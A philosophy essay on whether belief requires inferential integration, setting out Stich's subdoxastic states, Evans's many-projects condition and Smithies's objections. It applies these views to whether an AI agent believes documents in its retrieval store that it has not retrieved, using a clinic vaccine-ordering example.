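# Inferential integration as a requirement for belief, and whether an AI agent believes documents it has not retrieved

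## Standing beliefs and how an AI agent uses a document store

In the philosophy of mind, a state is inferentially integrated if a person can use it as a premise with almost any of their other beliefs and can arrive at it by inference from them. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at ten can combine that belief with beliefs about the length of a concert, the price of a taxi or a friend's habit of running late, and reach a different conclusion each time. Around 1980, the philosophers Stephen Stich and Gareth Evans argued that inferential integration distinguishes beliefs from other states that carry information. On a strict reading, a state that cannot combine freely with the rest of what a person believes and wants is not a belief.

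AI agents give the integration requirement a new application. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or placing an order. Many agents keep much of their information outside the model, in a collection of texts they can search. The model cannot reason from a text in the collection until a search copies it into the model's input. Even a true and important text that the agent wrote itself may go unused in its reasoning nearly all the time. The question is whether the agent believes the text while it is not in the model's input.

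### Standing and occurrent belief

Something can be a belief even when it is not in use. Most adults have a belief about their mother's maiden name but can go months without thinking of it. Philosophers call a belief that is out of mind a standing belief, or sometimes a dispositional one. An occurrent belief is one that is in mind or in use at the moment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the judgement rarely comes to the front of his mind. His belief is occurrent when it does and standing the rest of the time.

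The same entry compares this to the difference between what something is prone to do and what it is doing. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, as long as she would run one under some conditions. Likewise, there must be some circumstances in which a standing belief would be used.

Under this definition, a belief can be "in use" without being conscious. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, rejects the common assumption that an occurrent state must be conscious and proposes that occurrent states are active states. For example, a belief that the corner shop sells milk can guide someone to the shop while they think about something else. This account also suits software, because one can ask whether a text plays a part in a computation without first settling whether anything in the computer is conscious.

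Few people think that a belief ends when attention moves on. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), better known for its claim that a man's notebook can hold his beliefs, begins with an ordinary case of remembering. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. It seems clear that she believed this before she consulted her memory, and we don't say that the belief disappears when she falls asleep. Counting only occurrent beliefs, those currently in mind, would exclude most of the beliefs that people attribute to one another every day, and Clark and Chalmers call that position extreme.

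Another argument for stored beliefs appeals to simplicity. Frise (2018) sets it out in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* before questioning it. You put your phone in your pocket, believing it is there. An hour later it rings and you reach for it, again believing it is there. It is simpler to suppose that you kept the belief than that it ceased to exist and a new one with the same content replaced it.

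Philosophers do not entirely agree about standing beliefs. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, holds that only occurrent states are mental without qualification, because standing states affect behaviour only through occurrent ones. Frise thinks the simplicity argument fails if having a belief means holding a representation with the right content, since psychologists find that memory rebuilds much of its content during recall. But Frise leaves open the rival view that a belief is a set of dispositions, in which case Inga's belief persists overnight. These disputes concern what a standing belief consists in and how central it is to the mind. They give no special reason to hold a document to a stricter standard than a dormant memory.

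Storage alone is not enough for belief either. The Stanford entry describes a robot that stores a sentence giving the chemical formula for water. The sentence might count as a belief if the robot is disposed to access it on relevant occasions, such as when someone asks what water is made of. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some standing beliefs are easier to reach than others, and different prompts bring up different ones. Clark and Chalmers allow for poor access in their example of Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her thinking. Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can get at the information, but we would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle for it, with mixed results. How an agent gets at its documents therefore matters a good deal to whether it believes them.

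### One retrieval cycle

The information in an agent's output can come from three places. The first is the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds to its input. They hold much general knowledge, such as the fact that heat spoils vaccines. The second is the context window, the text the model processes when it produces its next output, which typically includes the agent's instructions and the user's latest message. The third is the store, the collection of documents outside the model that the agent can search. A document here is any single entry, from one sentence to a whole file. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a store as a way of moving an agent's state out of the model and into a lasting structure, from which selected pieces return when relevant.

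Retrieval is the search that selects text from the document store and copies it into the context window. In a common design, one cycle runs as follows.

1. The software indexes the documents. As each one enters the store, an embedding model, which is usually separate from the language model that will later answer, converts its text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to receive vectors that point in similar directions. This usually happens well before anyone asks a question to which the document matters, and it leaves the language model's weights as they were.

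2. A message arrives and the software forms a query. The simplest query is the message itself, though that is often a poor choice. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs a log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question at all. Some systems therefore have the language model rewrite the message first. Its weights and its current context window can then shape the query, but documents still waiting in the store cannot.

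3. The software scores documents for similarity to the query. It converts the query into a vector $q$ and compares it with each document's vector $d$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, $\frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$, which is 1 when they point the same way. (With very large stores it uses a shortcut that finds the nearest vectors without checking every one.) A document's content can make a difference here only through its score. The score relates the document to the query and to nothing else, so at no point does this step set two documents side by side and ask whether one bears on the other.

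4. The software copies the top few documents into the context window. How many is a setting, usually written $k$. The others stay where they are, and the model ordinarily receives no notice of what they contain.

5. The model produces an answer from everything now in its context window. This is the first point in the cycle at which the content of a retrieved document can combine with the instructions, with the user's message and with what the model has in its weights.

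Du sums up the agent's side of this in one equation:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input it has just received, $M_t$ is its memory, $g_t$ is its current goals, $\mathcal{R}$ is the operation that reads from memory, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. If $M_t$ is the document store, the store appears only inside $\mathcal{R}$. If two stores differ in a thousand documents but the search returns the same text from both, the model receives the same input and assigns the same probability to every possible answer. Deleting an unretrieved document, or rewriting it to state the opposite, would therefore not change these probabilities as long as the search still returned the same results.

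The proviso about the search results is needed because other documents can crowd a document out of them. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, gave agents a six-turn task about a trip, with five facts to recall and a context window too small to hold the conversation. Without a store, the agents recalled none of the five. With one, agents built on four different models averaged between 3.6 and 4.8. The agents saved as many as 17 items but searched only once per run, for the top eight, and every fact they missed was in the store but outside those eight. Some of those eight places went to duplicates. Blocking duplicate saves raised the averages to between 4.8 and 5.0, with no change to how the agents searched.

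The limits of a single search depend partly on the agent's design. Khan and Lipizzi distinguish agents that search at most once per exchange with the user from agents that can search at every step of their reasoning. The second kind may read one document, notice a name in it and look that name up. Depending on the system, either fixed rules or the model itself determines when to search. More searching gives a document more chances to be retrieved, but each search still returns only some of the documents. Du observes that the hard part with large stores is retrieving the most useful records when the search ranks them by similarity.

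### The vaccine example

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to order supplies and arrange their collection. The agent's instructions, which are always in its context window, include the rule that vaccines must stay refrigerated. Its document store holds several hundred documents, three of which matter here. A nurse writes, "Where do I collect Monday's vaccines?" The agent uses the message as its query, searches once, and copies only the top result into the context window ($k = 1$). The scores below are invented.

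| Document | Text | Similarity to the query | Copied into the context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | "All vaccine stock is kept at Dock Street" | 0.84 | Yes |
| D2 | "The refrigeration at Dock Street was shut down in March" | 0.41 | No |
| D3 | "All vaccine stock is kept at Hill Road" | 0.82 | No |

The search returns only D1, and the agent tells the nurse to go to Dock Street. This answer is sensible given what was in the context window. If D2 had also been there, the model could have reasoned that the vaccines are at Dock Street, that Dock Street has had no refrigeration since March, and that vaccines must stay refrigerated, so something is badly wrong and the nurse should not simply collect them. If D3 had been there, the model would have had two incompatible locations and could have asked which was current.

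D2 and D3 were not retrieved, for different reasons. D3 matches D1 almost word for word and scored only 0.02 lower, so a slight rewording of the question might reverse their order. Setting $k$ to 2 would have included D3. D2 scored much lower because it mentions neither vaccines nor collecting anything. We can suppose that a few dozen routine entries about vaccine orders score higher than D2, so even $k = 10$ would leave it out. D2's importance to the nurse depends on an inference that runs through D1 and the refrigeration rule, and similarity to the nurse's question doesn't measure that. If the nurse had asked whether the fridges at Dock Street were working, D2 would probably have come first.

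The example also assumes that the clinic's software adds new documents without changing old ones. Some systems use write-time revision, which checks and changes old entries when a new one arrives. Such a system might have removed D1 when D3 was stored.

Philosophers disagree about whether any program has beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the older literature would credit thermostats and chess computers with belief only on theories that treat belief as largely dispositional, whereas large language models might qualify on a wider range of theories. This section assumes, for argument's sake, that an agent built on such a model has some beliefs. The best candidates are its commitments, meaning whatever it already accepts and reasons from, in its weights or its context window. For the clinic's agent, these would include the refrigeration rule and, once the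 search has returned D1, the location of the stock. Anyone who rejects the assumption will also deny that the agent believes D2, but for reasons unrelated to retrieval.

The documents that the search did not retrieve raise two questions. The first is whether the agent believes D2 and D3 before it retrieves them. A reason to say yes is that Inga's belief about the museum also lay unused in memory until she needed it. A reason to say no is that her belief came to mind when she needed it, whereas D2 stayed in the store when the nurse's errand depended on it.

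The other question is whether the agent is irrational for storing both D1 and D3. As long as the clinic has any vaccine stock, the two cannot both be true of the same day. A person who believed both would have contradictory beliefs, which philosophers usually count as a failure of rationality. A filing cabinet that holds two conflicting letters is not irrational, though whoever keeps the files may be. Whether the clinic's agent is more like the person with contradictory beliefs or the filing cabinet depends partly on whether its unretrieved documents are beliefs.

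## Stich's distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states

A person's mind holds a good deal of information that the person does not believe. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) examined psychological states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs. He called them subdoxastic, from the Greek *doxa*, meaning opinion. He thought people can tell these states from beliefs as soon as someone describes an example, and he wanted to know which features they are responding to. Stich thought the distinction marked a real boundary in the mind, one that much of the best cognitive psychology of the time had overlooked. Inferential integration is half of his account of where that boundary lies.

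### Three examples

After seeing a few grammatical sentences and a few ungrammatical ones, fluent speakers can sort new sentences consistently, even if they have never studied grammar. They can't explain how they do it. The sentence just sounds right or wrong to them. Something complicated must happen between hearing the sentence and forming the belief that it is grammatical, and Stich supposes that this process draws on stored information about the rules of the language. (He doubted that speakers store grammar as a set of rules, but the assumption keeps the example simple.) The speaker believes that the sentence is grammatical, but it seems wrong to say that they also believe the rules.

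The second example comes from vision. Béla Julesz filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with random black and white dots and showed one copy of the pattern to each eye. When the two copies were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, it seemed to lie in front of the rest or behind it, depending on whether he had moved it toward the nose or the ears. Because the dots were random, neither copy alone gave any clue to depth. The visual system must have measured the difference between the images on the two retinas, which psychologists call binocular disparity. The viewers were not aware of this measurement and could say only that some dots looked nearer than others.

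In the last example, E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a young woman that were identical except that he had retouched one to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly said she looked more attractive in the retouched photograph. They could not say why, and most could not point to any difference between the two. Some state in each man presumably recorded the size of the pupils and influenced his opinion, but we hesitate to say that he believed the pupils were larger.

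In all three examples, someone forms a belief without inferring it from their other beliefs. Philosophers had long accepted that such beliefs must exist, since a chain of inferences has to start somewhere, but they had mostly left psychologists to explain what produces them.

### Access to consciousness

Stich finds two features that beliefs ordinarily have and his examples lack. One is access to consciousness. If you ask a normal, cooperative adult whether something they believe is true, they will generally say yes. Most adults can also tell you that they believe it. This is a separate ability, since toddlers can agree that something is true but often can't answer "Do you believe that?" Even if someone lies, or is temporarily paralysed and can't reply, the content will usually come to mind when they hear the question.

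Nobody has this sort of access to binocular disparity or to the stored rules of their grammar. Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be much less work if people could report those rules.

Stich is willing to count a state as a belief if some mechanism is actively blocking access to it, as with the unconscious beliefs that psychoanalysts describe and a patient cannot report. His claim concerns what would happen if nothing interfered. He is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are closed to consciousness by their nature.

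The pupil example is harder, because at least some of the men might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, and ordinary beliefs also stay out of mind until a question brings them up. Stich admits that the inclination to deny belief is weaker here than in his other examples, but he still thinks it is strong. He explains it by contrasting the men with a woman who is asked for her mother's maiden name while she is thinking about other things. The question revives a belief she has had all along. When someone asks one of Hess's men about the pupils, the question starts a process that forms a new belief, perhaps with the help of the state that had already recorded their size.

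These two episodes might look the same to an observer, because in both a person who was not thinking about the matter hears a question and answers it correctly. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the person believed it beforehand, and the same doubt applies to an agent that answers correctly after retrieving a document. For Stich, the episodes differ in which inferences the stored information could contribute to before anyone asked.

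### Inferential integration

The other feature is inferential integration. Beliefs are, in Stich's phrase, "inferentially promiscuous," meaning that almost any of them can help lead to almost any other. If you believe $p$ and then come to believe that if $p$ then $q$, you may well conclude $q$, and $q$ can be about anything you have some reason to connect with $p$. Beliefs also support conclusions that are only probable. These connections are potential, and Stich does not suppose that people draw every conclusion open to them or that the conclusions they draw always follow.

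His main illustration concerns the linguist Noam Chomsky. Let $r$ be a rule of grammar that your language-processing system stores. You study some linguistics and come to believe that if $r$ holds, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Your mind now contains both premises of a very simple argument:

1. $r$. (Your language system stores this.)
2. If $r$, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. (You believe this.)

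Yet you do not conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Someone who believed $r$ probably would, even if $r$ were false. On Stich's assumptions, your stored rule helps you understand what people say and gives rise to beliefs about which sentences are grammatical. But you cannot use it as a premise together with your beliefs about linguists.

The isolation also runs in the other direction, from beliefs to the stored state. Suppose that at some stage in Julesz's experiment your visual system represents that a dot on the left retina lies five seconds of arc further toward the nose than the matching dot on the right. Call this information $d$. You could come to believe $d$ by hearing it from a person you trust, reading it off an instrument, or inferring it from some belief $p$ together with the belief that if $p$ then $d$. Stich thinks that probably none of your beliefs could lead by inference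 to the visual system's own representation of $d$. That state arises from the images on your retinas, and it leads to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other features of what you see.

The isolation of subdoxastic states is a matter of degree. Stich says that they are "largely" isolated, and he compares the narrow range of inferences open to them with the vast range open to beliefs. The state that records pupil size is an example of partial isolation. Suppose one of Hess's men also believes that the earlobes are larger in the retouched photograph. If he believed that the pupils were larger too, he could conclude that several of the woman's features had grown. He is unlikely to conclude this while his mind registers the pupils without his noticing them, though he might if he came to notice them.

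Ordinary beliefs are not perfectly integrated either. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, asks whether any four-letter English word ends in E-N-Y. You might well be unable to think of one, even though you could easily spell "deny" if asked. You have the belief that answers the question but can't use it. Marley-Payne concludes that it is plausible to require a belief to combine with enough other beliefs, but not with all of them.

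Stich can accept this, because he says "almost any" and allows that some inferences that logic permits may be psychologically impossible. He does not say how many inferential connections are enough for a state to count as a belief. Grammar rules and disparity measurements have far too few on any reasonable standard, but states with a moderate number are open to dispute.

In Stich's picture of the mind, beliefs form a single subsystem, open to consciousness, in which each belief can interact with nearly all the others. Subdoxastic states belong to various special-purpose subsystems, such as those for language and vision. States within one of these subsystems may interact a great deal with one another, but they have few connections to beliefs and probably even fewer to states in other special-purpose subsystems.

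### Harman's objection

Gilbert Harman had already defended a view on which the distinction seems to disappear. Harman (1973), *Thought*, defines mental states by their role in a functional system, so there is good reason to call a state a belief if it plays the role of one. Stich reconstructs the argument against his own position roughly as follows.

1. Perception involves inference. People judge how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture, and it is natural to say that they infer the distance.
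2. The inference goes all the way back to the stimulation of the retina. Even the way things look depends on inference from such cues, so there is no more basic visual experience for the inference to start from.
3. Inference is a relation among beliefs only.
4. So the stimulations of the retina are beliefs, and so are the states that the visual system infers from them.

Harman cautiously concludes that there is "some reason" to count retinal stimulations among a perceiver's beliefs, because they serve as premises when the perceiver works out what is there.

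Stich largely agrees that perception involves inference. He objects only that Harman relies too much on how natural the word "inference" sounds. The central question is an empirical one, whether the processes that lead from the retina to a belief work in fundamentally the same way as ordinary reasoning from one belief to another. Stich thought that then-recent models of perception and problem solving made it plausible that they do.

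Stich rejects the third step. If psychologists find that the visual system makes inferences, he says, this will show that states other than beliefs can take part in inference, not that everyone believes a great many things about their own retinas. On this view, a state can supply information for reasoning without being a belief, even if the reasoning produces a belief.

Harman can seem to be stretching the word "belief", and Stich the word "inference", but Stich argues that their dispute is about whether the old boundary around beliefs separates states that really differ. If everyone adopted Harman's usage and called retinal stimulations beliefs, people would still be able to report and freely combine some states and not others, and psychologists would have to invent a new term for the states we now call beliefs.

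Stich also argues that Harman himself needs the boundary. If a retinal stimulation is a belief, it should be possible to say what the person believes. Harman rejects the obvious answer, that they believe their retinal nerve is being stimulated in a certain way, because most people know nothing about their retinal nerves. He says instead that the stimulation itself is the belief, and that its content may be impossible to put into words.

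Stich says we are so sure that ordinary people have no beliefs about their retinal nerves because such beliefs would be very peculiar, since people could not report them and could hardly reason from them. Any other sentence Harman might choose to express the state's content would have the same problem. If we say instead that the state carries information without being a belief, we can describe its content in ordinary words without implying that the person believes it.

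This is a good reply to the charge that the distinction is empty, because it shows that even someone who rejects the distinction in theory still uses it. But it doesn't show that a belief must be both accessible to consciousness and inferentially integrated. A retinal stimulation is neither, so the example leaves open whether a state with only one of these properties could be a belief.

### When access and integration come apart

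Stich ends his paper by asking why access and integration go together. He suspects that this is not an accident but offers no argument. His clearest examples, grammar rules and disparity measurements, lack both features, so they cannot show which matters more. Smithies (2012), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, therefore changes the Chomsky example so that the stored rule has only one of them.

Smithies asks which mental states are subject to norms of rationality. You are not irrational if your language system stores a principle of syntax that you, as a linguist, deny, but you would be if you also believed the principle. Smithies takes this difference as the mark of belief and asks what explains it. In each of his cases, you believe that if $r$ then Chomsky is mistaken.

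| How your mind holds $r$ | Do you judge that $r$ when you consider it? | Do you infer that Chomsky is mistaken? | Verdict of Smithies |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary belief | Yes | Yes | Belief |
| As a stored grammar rule | No | No | Subdoxastic state |
| Accessible but isolated | Yes | No | Belief |
| Integrated but inaccessible | No | Yes | Subdoxastic state |

When $r$ is accessible but isolated, you readily judge that $r$ is true but have no tendency to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies thinks this is a failure of rationality, because anyone who believes a conditional and is disposed to judge that its "if" part is true is committed to its "then" part. He argues that only a belief could commit you in this way, so you believe $r$ despite its isolation.

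When $r$ is integrated but inaccessible, you are disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but you do not judge that $r$ is true when you consider whether it is. Smithies finds this irrational as well, because you are drawing a conclusion from a premise you would not endorse. The rational response here is not to draw the conclusion. He says that the stored rule is not a belief, however freely it combines with your other states, because it does not commit you to the conclusion.

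Smithies holds that a belief is a disposition to make a conscious judgement. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a 2019 post on The Brains Blog, he adds that the judgement must express the stored state and not merely coincide with it. If one of Hess's men looks again and judges that the pupils are larger, his judgement may agree with what his mind had already registered without expressing an earlier belief. So Smithies need not call a state a belief just because the right question would produce a matching answer.

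Smithies explains the link between access and rationality through critical reflection. A belief is rational, roughly, if it would survive an ideal process of reflection, and we can reflect only on what introspection can reach. He also argues that if inaccessible states could justify beliefs about the world, someone might be justified in believing something as odd as "It is raining, and I have no justification for believing that it is raining."

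If he is right, the strict reading of the integration requirement is false, because an isolated belief is still a belief, even though rational people ought to integrate their beliefs. His view also implies that a creature with no conscious experience has no beliefs. An AI agent without conscious experience would therefore not believe its documents, whether or not it had retrieved them.

Philosophers have challenged both verdicts. Malmgren (2023), in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, objects that the accessible but isolated case leaves out why you fail to draw the conclusion. If something interferes, such as brain damage, and you would draw it otherwise, you may be irrational, but $r$ is not truly isolated, just as a repressed belief is not inaccessible in Stich's sense. If instead $r$ belongs to a part of the mind that normally has no connection to your beliefs about linguists,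 $r$ is isolated, but it is much less clear that you are irrational. Malmgren doubts that rationality can require people to do what they could not do without substantially rebuilding their minds.

This objection is strongest against the Chomsky example, where the whole charge of irrationality rests on an inference that you fail to draw.

A later example avoids part of the difficulty. In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies imagines Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. The case is an idealised version of the Capgras delusion, a real psychiatric condition. Karl's conviction does not make him anxious or lead him to call the police, and Smithies stipulates that it is not disposed to have any of a belief's usual effects. Karl still seems irrational because he feels sure of something for which he has little evidence, and this criticism applies whether or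 not he can draw further conclusions.

Malmgren would probably not accept that Karl has a belief. She finds it very implausible that someone could believe something without the slightest tendency to reconsider it in light of evidence, unless something was interfering. She adds that real patients with the delusion very likely do suffer from interference, so they don't show that a belief can be isolated by nature. The disagreement over Karl is then about whether a feeling of conviction is enough for belief, and the example alone can't settle that.

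The verdict on the integrated but inaccessible rule is easier to dispute. Smithies says that you should not draw the conclusion because you would not judge the premise to be true. Someone who thinks that integration is enough for belief can reply that you do believe the premise but can't tell that you do. You would then lack self-knowledge, but your inference might be perfectly reasonable. Malmgren takes an intermediate position, on which some inaccessible states are well integrated with our beliefs and can help to justify them, but are not beliefs themselves.

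Marley-Payne gives an example of a state that guides action while the person sincerely denies its content. Ben hears that roadworks have closed the bridge he uses on his way to work. He tells people that he will have to go another way, but in the morning he sets off toward the bridge as usual. He takes his dry cleaning, though he passes the cleaner's only on the old route, and if he wants a bagel he changes course to stop at the deli. Marley-Payne argues that the state behind Ben's driving is integrated enough to count as a belief, because it combines with his other information and whatever he wants that morning.

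## Evans's condition that a belief must serve many projects

Ben's drive to work depends on what he wants that morning and what he believes about the bridge. Gareth Evans made this connection with goals part of his account of belief. His paper "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge", a reply to a chapter by Crispin Wright, appeared in Holtzman and Leich's *Wittgenstein, to follow a rule* (1981). The paper is mainly about language, but it discusses belief because Evans wanted to say what kind of state a speaker's knowledge of a language is.

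### A language of one hundred sentences

People constantly understand sentences they have never heard before. Philosophers of language try to explain this with a theory of meaning, which has a limited number of axioms. The axioms give the meanings of words and of the ways of combining them, and the meaning of any sentence follows from them as a theorem. Fluent speakers can usually say what a sentence means, so it is natural to say that they know the theorems, but hardly any could state the axioms.

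Perhaps the axioms describe speakers even though speakers don't know them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares such speakers to a cyclist rounding a corner. Equations from physics correctly describe how she moves, but she keeps her balance without knowing them. Philosophers who think that speakers have some knowledge of the axioms call it tacit knowledge, and Evans tried to explain what having it would involve.

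He used a very small language. It has ten names, $a$, $b$, $c$ and so on, and ten predicates, $F$, $G$, $H$ and so on. Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, which makes 100 sentences. If $a$ stands for John and $F$ means "is bald", then $Fa$ means that John is bald. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out two theories that both give every sentence its correct meaning:

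- T1 has 100 axioms, one for each whole sentence.
- T2 has 21 axioms. Ten say what the names stand for, ten say what the predicates mean, and one says that a sentence is true if the thing named fits the predicate.

Since the two theories agree about every sentence, a speaker's understanding of whole sentences can't show which of them the speaker tacitly knows. Evans proposed to look instead at how that understanding comes about. On his account, to know T2 tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each name and predicate. Someone tacitly knows that $a$ stands for John if, whenever they hear $a$ joined to a predicate they tacitly understand, they are disposed to judge that the sentence is true just when the predicate applies to John. If the predicate means "is bald", for example, they judge that the sentence is true just when John is bald. The dispositions for predicates work in the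 same way, with the names varying.

By a disposition, Evans meant an underlying state, presumably in the brain, that causes a pattern in what the speaker does. A speaker who fits T1 has 100 of these states. A speaker who fits T2 has 20, and their response to any one sentence involves two of them.

This difference has observable consequences. Suppose a speaker has met $a$ only in $Ga$, and $F$ only in $Fb$. If they understand $Fa$ the first time they hear it, that is evidence for T2, because T1 gives no reason to expect it. If injuries that destroy a speaker's understanding of $Fa$ also tend to destroy their understanding of other sentences containing $a$ or $F$, that is evidence for T2 too.

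Wright agrees that such findings would be significant but doubts that they favour T2, because one could keep T1 and add that a single brain state underlies all ten sentences containing $a$. He also points out that T2 has 21 axioms while Evans's speaker has only 20 states. The axiom for joining names to predicates has no corresponding state, though T2 would be useless without it.

Patterns of loss can mislead in another way. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on the debate, recounts an example from the philosopher Martin Davies. A speaker stores the meanings of the 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. When the supply fails, the speaker loses a whole group of sentences at once and seems to have forgotten a word. T2 predicts the same pattern of losses, but here the cause has nothing to do with what the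 cells contain. Davies therefore also looked at what happens when speakers revise their understanding of an expression. The post concludes that none of this makes tacit knowledge a kind of knowledge, since it still has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts.

Evans denied that these states were beliefs, and his reason doesn't depend on whether his account of tacit knowledge works.

### The rat and the poisoned food

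According to Evans, a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects", where a project is anything the subject might be trying to achieve. Its influence on each project must also be "mediated by other beliefs".

Evans illustrated this with a rat that falls ill after eating a certain food and then avoids it. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person who believes that some soup is poisoned may avoid it too, but their belief could also lead to many other actions, depending on what else they want and believe. The examples below adapt those of Wright and the encyclopedia.

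| What the person wants | What else the person believes | What the person does with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| To stay well | Eating it would make me ill | Leaves it alone |
| To protect the family | They are about to have lunch | Throws it away |
| To harm an enemy | The enemy will eat whatever I serve | Serves it |
| To become immune | Small daily doses build up tolerance | Takes a spoonful a day |
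| To get out of an obligation | A little would make me ill without killing me | Eats a little |

The middle column shows what Evans meant by mediation. Someone who believes the soup is poisoned and wants to harm an enemy will still leave it in the kitchen if they think the enemy never touches soup. The belief therefore has no fixed effect of its own. The rat's state always keeps the rat away from the food, so calling that state a belief adds nothing to the observation that the rat once fell ill and now avoids that food.

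Mediation matters because a state can affect many activities without being a belief. The body's internal clock carries information about the time of day and affects appetite, sleep and concentration, and through them most of what a person does. But a traveller who has just flown from London to Tokyo may be wide awake at three in the morning despite knowing what time it is, because the clock's influence does not pass through what the traveller believes.

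Wright says we would begin to have a reason to explain the rat's behaviour by its beliefs and desires if it moved the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from the food and put some in the experimenter's tea.

Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a language is more like the ordinary rat's aversion than like the person's belief. He wrote that speakers use it only to speak and understand, and that it is "not even potentially" available for anything else. It cannot combine with the speaker's beliefs to produce new ones. It also makes no sense to explain a speaker's mistake by saying that a rule had slipped their mind, though we often explain lapses this way with beliefs. For example, someone who believes that the soup is poisoned might still taste it absent-mindedly while on the phone.

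Wright considers a speaker who believes that $Fa$ means that John is bald. The speaker can use this belief to inform someone about John, to lie about him or to decide to keep quiet. But suppose the speaker also believes the axiom that $a$ stands for John. This supposed belief only helps to produce beliefs about what sentences containing $a$ mean. Wright asks what desire could explain this use, and how else the speaker would use the belief if the desire were different. He can find no answer. In this respect, he thinks the axiom is a weaker candidate for belief than the rat's aversion, because we can at least imagine a rat with more varied aims.

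A belief can, it seems, have a very narrow subject and still meet Evans's condition. One might object that plenty of real knowledge serves few projects. John Campbell's example was knowledge of the plot of Dickens's *Bleak House*. Wright answers that what matters is whether the behaviour the knowledge explains would vary with the person's other beliefs and desires, not the range of subjects it bears on. Someone who knows how the novel ends might tell a friend who has an exam tomorrow, keep it from a friend who is halfway through, or invent a false ending to annoy someone.

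### How the condition differs from Stich's

Stich looked mainly at which other beliefs a state can help produce, while Evans also considered what the state can help the subject do.

Evans's condition adds less to Stich's condition about inference than it may seem. If a state can lead to almost any belief, it can lead to beliefs about how to get what one wants, so in a creature with many goals it can serve many of them. A creature with only one goal could meet Stich's condition but not Evans's. An example would be a machine that drew all sorts of conclusions about the weather and used them only to decide when to close a window. Evans's condition is also easier to check from outside, because an observer can change what the subject wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

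The larger difference is that Evans's condition, unlike Stich's account, does not mention consciousness. A state that combines freely with a person's beliefs and goals could meet the condition even if the person would sincerely deny its content, so Smithies would think it too weak. But one can apply the condition to an animal or a program without first finding out whether the animal or program is conscious.

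### The generality constraint

Evans's condition is connected with the generality constraint, a principle about concepts that he stated in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, if you can think that $a$ is $F$, you must have the concepts needed to think that $a$ is $G$, for every property $G$ that you have an idea of. For example, if you can think that the soup is poisoned, and you know what it is for something to be stale, you can also think that the soup is stale.

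*La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (Skidelsky, 2007) explains that to put a belief to many uses, you must be sensitive to what follows from it and what it follows from. This requires the belief to have parts that can recur in other beliefs. Suppose you conclude that the soup could kill a guest because it contains cyanide and cyanide can kill people. The inference depends on the idea of cyanide occurring in both premises.

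Davies built on this and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identified three marks of tacit knowledge. It is inaccessible to consciousness, it involves concepts that the speaker has only tacitly, and it is inferentially isolated from the speaker's other knowledge. As Skidelsky reconstructs his argument, the second mark explains the other two. You cannot bring a content to mind, or reason from it, unless you have the concepts that make it up. Most people have no concept of binocular disparity, although their visual systems measure it. Nothing guarantees that what the visual system represents can recombine with what the person thinks.

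This plausibly explains why disparity measurements stay isolated, but it works less well for a linguist, who has all the concepts needed to state a rule of grammar and still cannot reason from the copy stored in the language system. Davies can reply that the stored rule does not use the linguist's concepts. But it is then hard to say what using a concept means, other than that the state can combine with other beliefs containing the same concept. In that case, integration would explain what it is to use a concept, rather than the use of concepts explaining integration. Skidelsky also doubts, on different grounds, that Davies's appeal to concepts provides a principled distinction.

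The generality constraint is weaker than Evans's condition on belief, because it concerns which thoughts a person can have. You can have the thought that the soup is stale without believing it, so belief requires more than having the right concepts.

Skidelsky reports a different challenge, from Mark Richard, which bears on whether isolation shows anything. Someone believes that there will be trouble if Twain is asleep, and also believes that Clemens is asleep. They don't conclude that there will be trouble, even though Twain and Clemens are the same man. Both states are plainly beliefs, but they fail to combine because they represent the man in different ways. Richard suggests that beliefs and stored grammar rules may fail to combine for a similar reason.

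The comparison is fair up to a point. But once a person in this position learns that Twain is Clemens, they can draw the conclusion from the belief they already had about Clemens. There seems to be no fact a speaker could learn that would let them reason in this way from the language system's own copy of a rule. If a linguist taught them the rule, they would be reasoning from a new belief.

### Whether the condition applies only to explicit attitudes

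Jonathan Knowles and Bernhard Weiss have questioned whether knowledge of language should have to meet Evans's condition. As Waights Hickman (2020) presents the objection in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, an attitude may become useful for many projects because it is explicit, so that the person can put it into words and reflect on it. We should then expect knowledge that a speaker cannot put into words to have fewer uses, and that would be no reason to deny that it is knowledge.

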